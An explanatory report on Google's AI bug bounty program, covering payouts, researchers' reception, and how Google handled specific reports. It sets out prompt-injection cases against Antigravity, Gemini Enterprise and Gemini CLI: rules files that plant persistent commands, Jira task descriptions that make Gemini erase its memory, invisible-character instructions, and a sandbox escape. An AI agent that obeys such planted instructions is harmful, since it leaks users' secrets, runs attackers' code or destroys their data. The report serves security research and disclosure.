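Google paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers across all its programs in 2025, up from $11.8 million to 660 researchers in 2024. AI flaws accounted for about 5% of the 2025 total. That was nearly twice the $482,000 paid for abuse risks outside AI, but only about a quarter of the $3.7 million paid for flaws in Chrome.

The AI VRP paid its $350,000 or $390,000 in less than three months, which would be a much faster pace than $430,000 in two years. However, Google launched the program alongside another invitation-only event, in Mexico City, where 38 researchers attacked AI products, Android and Google Cloud. Arghire reports in *Google Paid Out $458,000 at Live Hacking Event* that they submitted 107 bugs, and Google later raised the event's total to $566,000. Google has not said how much of this was for AI flaws, so much of the program's early payout may have gone to a few dozen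 invited experts.

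## How did researchers respond, and how have the rules worked in practice?

There is little direct evidence of how researchers received the program. One news aggregator wrote that many welcomed the program's focus but thought $30,000 was too little to compete with private sales of exploits and wanted Google to assess reports faster. No researcher seems to have made these complaints under their own name. Launch-day coverage such as Android Authority's *Google's ready to pay up to $20,000 if you can break Gemini* (2025) quotes no outsiders. Researchers who later published accounts of their own reports mostly disputed which flaws Google accepts, not how much it pays.

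### Is $30,000 too little?

Private buyers of exploits, such as spy agencies and criminal groups, want attacks that work reliably against a chosen target and stay secret long enough to justify the price. Attacks that need no action by the victim are worth the most. According to SecurityWeek, Google pays up to $1.5 million for one that takes lasting control of the security chip in its Pixel phones.

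Most AI flaws would be harder to sell. Prompt injections are less reliable than conventional exploits, and the planted text leaves evidence. Gemini also runs on Google's servers, where the company can block an attack for all users at once, whereas a phone stays vulnerable until its owner installs an update. But a spy agency that wanted to read one official's inbox might not care if the attack stopped working a week later. Google's $30,000 is probably too little to outbid a private buyer for a dependable attack of that kind.

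Google may not need to outbid anyone, though, because bounty researchers also have permission to test the product, don't have to wonder what the buyer will do with the flaw, and can eventually publish their work. Publication is very valuable to security companies, whose posts about such flaws double as advertising.

Even a small reward can attract researchers. In *Google paid me $15,000 for this Prompt Injection bug*, Behi describes finding after a few hours of testing that a malicious email could tamper with Gemini's memory. Google paid $1,337 a few days after the report. Behi concluded that other researchers were neglecting this kind of flaw and kept looking.

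Researchers who automate their work can also make up for smaller rewards by reporting more flaws, so the maximum for a single report may matter less than it seems. One known as Brutecat says that an AI-assisted system for testing more than 1,500 of Google's APIs, the interfaces that programs use to communicate with its services, earned over $500,000 in less than three months. The money was not specifically for AI flaws, and TechRepublic's *Google Bug Hunter Claims $500K From AI-Assisted Vulnerability Pipeline* (2026) notes that Google has not confirmed the total.

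### Known issues in Antigravity

On 18 November 2025, six weeks after opening the AI VRP, Google released Antigravity, a programming tool whose AI agents write code, run commands and use a browser. Google had licensed code from Windsurf, a similar, earlier tool, for about $2.4 billion. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found that Antigravity had many of the flaws he had reported to Windsurf in May 2025.

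Rehberger's post on Embrace The Red, *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, describes five weaknesses. Instructions in a source file or a project-management ticket could make the IDE's agent leak a developer's secrets or run an attacker's commands. Rehberger writes that Google began listing such problems publicly as known issues after researchers started reporting them, and he guesses that the release caught Google's security team "a bit off guard". Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, pointed out that known issues cannot earn a reward.

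Google had released Antigravity with serious weaknesses and would not pay anyone who reported them, although a company gains little by paying for reports of problems it already knows about. The list of known issues was also very broad. It included all leaks of private data from Antigravity's main agent through indirect prompt injection, even though leaking private data is one of the best-paid categories in the AI VRP. An entry that broad may also exclude flaws that Google doesn't know about.

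Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) criticizes Google's handling of a report about Antigravity. On 19 November the company, which tests the security of AI systems, reported that a malicious project could plant a command in Antigravity's global settings. The command would then run every time the program started, even after the user reinstalled it. Google closed the report two days later, saying it already knew about the issue. Mindgard objected, and Google reopened the report the same day.

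On 25 November Mindgard noticed that Google had widened its description of the data leaks it already knew about. Google had not told Mindgard about the change. Mindgard published its findings that day. Google then replied that it had passed the report to the product team, but that the flaw seemed "not severe enough to qualify for a reward". It left the final decision to the reward panel. Mindgard's account, last updated on 8 December, ends before the panel's decision.

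Mindgard was right that neither known issue covered its flaw. One covered leaking data, whereas this attack installed a backdoor. The other covered running commands, but only if the user let the agent run some of them automatically. On its own page, Google asked researchers to report attacks that worked with that setting off, as Mindgard's did.

The company also argues, less convincingly, that the flaw is not a prompt injection. It says Antigravity treats a project's rules file as trusted instructions, so the agent was working as designed. But a stranger wrote the rules, and the developer whose computer runs the command never asked for it.

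Google's view of the severity is also open to doubt. The developer has to open the attacker's project and mark it as trusted, which makes the attack less likely to succeed. But Antigravity's AI features do not work in an untrusted project, so most people will click through the warning. The planted command can then do anything on the computer that the user can.

Google did pay for another attack on Antigravity a few months later. Lisichkin (2026), in *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*, found that the agent's file-search tool did not check its input properly, so an attacker could use a search to run code on the developer's computer. The attack worked even in Secure Mode, Antigravity's strictest setting. Lisichkin, who works for Pillar Security, reported the flaw through the AI VRP on 7 January 2026. Google accepted the report on 24 January and marked the flaw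 as fixed on 28 February, and the panel awarded a bounty of undisclosed size on 26 March.

Lisichkin's report demonstrated the flaw with a direct prompt injection, which the AI VRP excludes. But instructions in a downloaded source file could trigger the same flaw, so an attacker could use it against someone else. Google's decision suggests that the exclusion depends on whom the attack can harm, not on how the researcher demonstrates it. The flaw was also a coding error that engineers could fix without retraining a model, which probably helped.

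### How much must the attacker and the victim do?

Google paid for only one of two other flaws reported in Antigravity. *The Space Race* (Magid and Kupchik, 2026) describes two ways to steal the token that identifies a user to the tool's AI service. In one, a malicious program already running on the user's computer reads the token from memory. Google dismissed this report because its policy is to ignore attacks that need local access. The other used a web page that Antigravity exposed on Macs, from which others on the network could read the token. Google paid for that report and deployed a fix in January 2026.

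In both cases, the stolen token lets the attacker impersonate the user, so the decisions depended on what the attacker needed beforehand. This is a conventional distinction, since a malicious program on someone's computer can usually do plenty of damage without an AI tool. Magid and Kupchik, who work for Lumia Security, reply that an attacker with the token could make Antigravity's own process delete or encrypt files, making it harder for security software to detect the real culprit. That is an advantage, but only to an attacker who has already broken in. The researchers do not say which program handled their reports, but Google may have treated both as ordinary security reports because neither theft involves manipulating a model.

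Behi's $15,000 report concerned Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for businesses, which can read a user's tasks in the project-tracking service Jira. An attacker who shared a Jira project with the victim could assign them a task with instructions to Gemini in its description. When the victim asked Gemini to summarise their tasks, it followed the instructions and erased everything it had remembered about the victim. The attack relied on the victim asking for a summary, but Google evidently did not consider such an ordinary request too much to require. Behi had looked for a more harmful attack, but Gemini typically asks for approval before it sends an email or changes a calendar. Gemini's memory was the only data Behi found that the assistant would change without asking.

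Behi does not date the reports or name the program that paid, but the amounts offer some clues. The $1,337 for the earlier flaw is an amount from Google's old abuse grid. The $15,000 is more than that grid allowed and twice the most the AI VRP pays for context manipulation, even with a 50% bonus. If the AI VRP paid it, the panel probably classed the deletion as a rogue action. The program would then pay far more for a flaw that erases an assistant's memory than for one that plants false information in it, although the false information might do more harm.

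Google has also changed its mind about how careful users should be. On 13 August 2025 a researcher reported a flaw in Gemini CLI, which lets programmers use Gemini by typing commands in a terminal. A file in a downloaded project could define a custom command that made the tool run commands the user had blocked. Google rejected the report on 5 September, arguing that users start custom commands themselves and should review them before installing them. The researcher answered that the confirmation screen hid the malicious part, so even a careful user would miss it. According to *Exploiting a parsing flaw in Gemini CLI to execute any command*, Google accepted the report and paid for it on 7 October, the day after the AI VRP opened. The model played no part in the flaw, so the case mainly concerns Google's general view of user responsibility, but it is a useful precedent for AI agents, which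 often ask users to approve actions they cannot fully see.

Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail reported that Gemini obeys instructions in emails and calendar invitations written in characters that people cannot see, according to Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini*. Google declined to fix this in September 2025. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's reason, that the attack "can only result in social engineering", which means tricking a person rather than a system. By that reasoning, Google would probably also reject a report of hidden text that makes an email summary display a fraudster's phone number.

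The argument is plausible for an assistant that only writes summaries, but it fails for one that can take actions. Two months later, Rehberger used the same kind of invisible text to make Antigravity's agent run commands. Under the AI VRP, a researcher would do better to report what the hidden text makes the assistant do than to report that the assistant can read it.

The dates in these cases also roughly test the complaint about speed. Mindgard got a decision in two days, although Google reversed it. Lisichkin waited 17 days for Google to accept his report and 78 days for the bounty. The Gemini CLI researcher waited 23 days for a rejection and another 32 for the reversal. A long wait for payment matters more to someone who lives on bounties than to a security company. These few published cases are not a fair sample, because people are more likely to write about reports that led to an argument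 or a large reward.

### Flaws that do not fit a bounty

The AI VRP has no category for bias or misinformation, and none of these researchers was reporting either. Longpre and colleagues found that reporting systems often accept only certain kinds of problem. Their definition of a flaw covers anything that lets an AI system violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, so it could include a chatbot rating identical job applications differently depending on the applicant's name.

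Google directs reports of offensive or biased replies to the feedback function in each product. This works for a single offensive reply but less well for bias, because each reply may look reasonable until somebody compares hundreds of them. A researcher who has done this needs to submit a dataset and explain the method, and a feedback button is poorly suited to that.

Longpre and colleagues propose FLARE-AI, a common reporting system for all kinds of AI flaw. The reporter answers a few questions to classify the problem, and the form then shows the fields that apply. Only six fields are compulsory, compared with eight or nine in the AI VRP's form, and the reporter can remain anonymous, which Google's form does not allow. FLARE-AI then produces a standardised report, which the reporter can download or send in one step to several developers, to coordinators such as the CERT centre at Carnegie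 Mellon University, and to public incident databases.

This would be most useful for flaws that several companies share. BGR reports that the invisible characters also worked against DeepSeek and Grok, so anyone who wanted to tell all three companies would have had to work out three reporting procedures. Google collaborated on FLARE-AI, and a Google employee co-wrote the paper. But the system does not pay anyone, and it cannot make Google act on a report about bias. Its main advantage over the feedback function is that people outside Google can also receive the report.

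### Too many reports

A wider scope would bring in more reports, and in 2026 bug bounty programs were already struggling to handle the reports they received. AI tools had made it much easier to find real flaws and even easier to write reports of nonexistent ones. Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, compared with about $17 million to 344 researchers the year before, according to The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties*. The average per researcher fell from about $49,000 to about $36,000. Apple limited how many flaws each researcher could report.

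Google took its most drastic step in the bounty program for the open-source software it releases, such as the programming language Go. Keverenge recounts that in March 2026 Google said this program was receiving a "massive surge in AI-generated reports". Some contained invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw, and others identified real coding errors that no attacker could reach. Google began demanding stronger proof for some reports and dropped rewards for certain flaws in the program's lower tiers.

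On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in the open-source program because the vast majority of the automated submissions were invalid. It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. The pause does not affect reports sent before that date (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Researchers can still report supply-chain flaws, which could let an attacker tamper with the software before it reaches users.

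The pause did not apply to the AI VRP, and Google does not appear to have restricted that program's intake. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a poster by Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo for the 2026 DEF CON conference, describes a working program and mentions no limits on submissions. In October, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) still listed the AI VRP as the place to report flaws in open-source projects closely linked to Google's AI products. Poireault also quotes Google's advice to look for flaws covered by its other programs instead, which could send some of the automated reports to the AI VRP.

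The AI VRP may be easier to defend against invalid reports, because a researcher can demonstrate an attack on a live product and Google's engineers can try to repeat it. But the engineers may have to try a prompt injection several times before dismissing it. The bonus for well-written reports could also become a problem, because AI has made long, detailed write-ups easy to produce. For that reason, Google now wants Chrome bug reports to be short and include proof of the bug.
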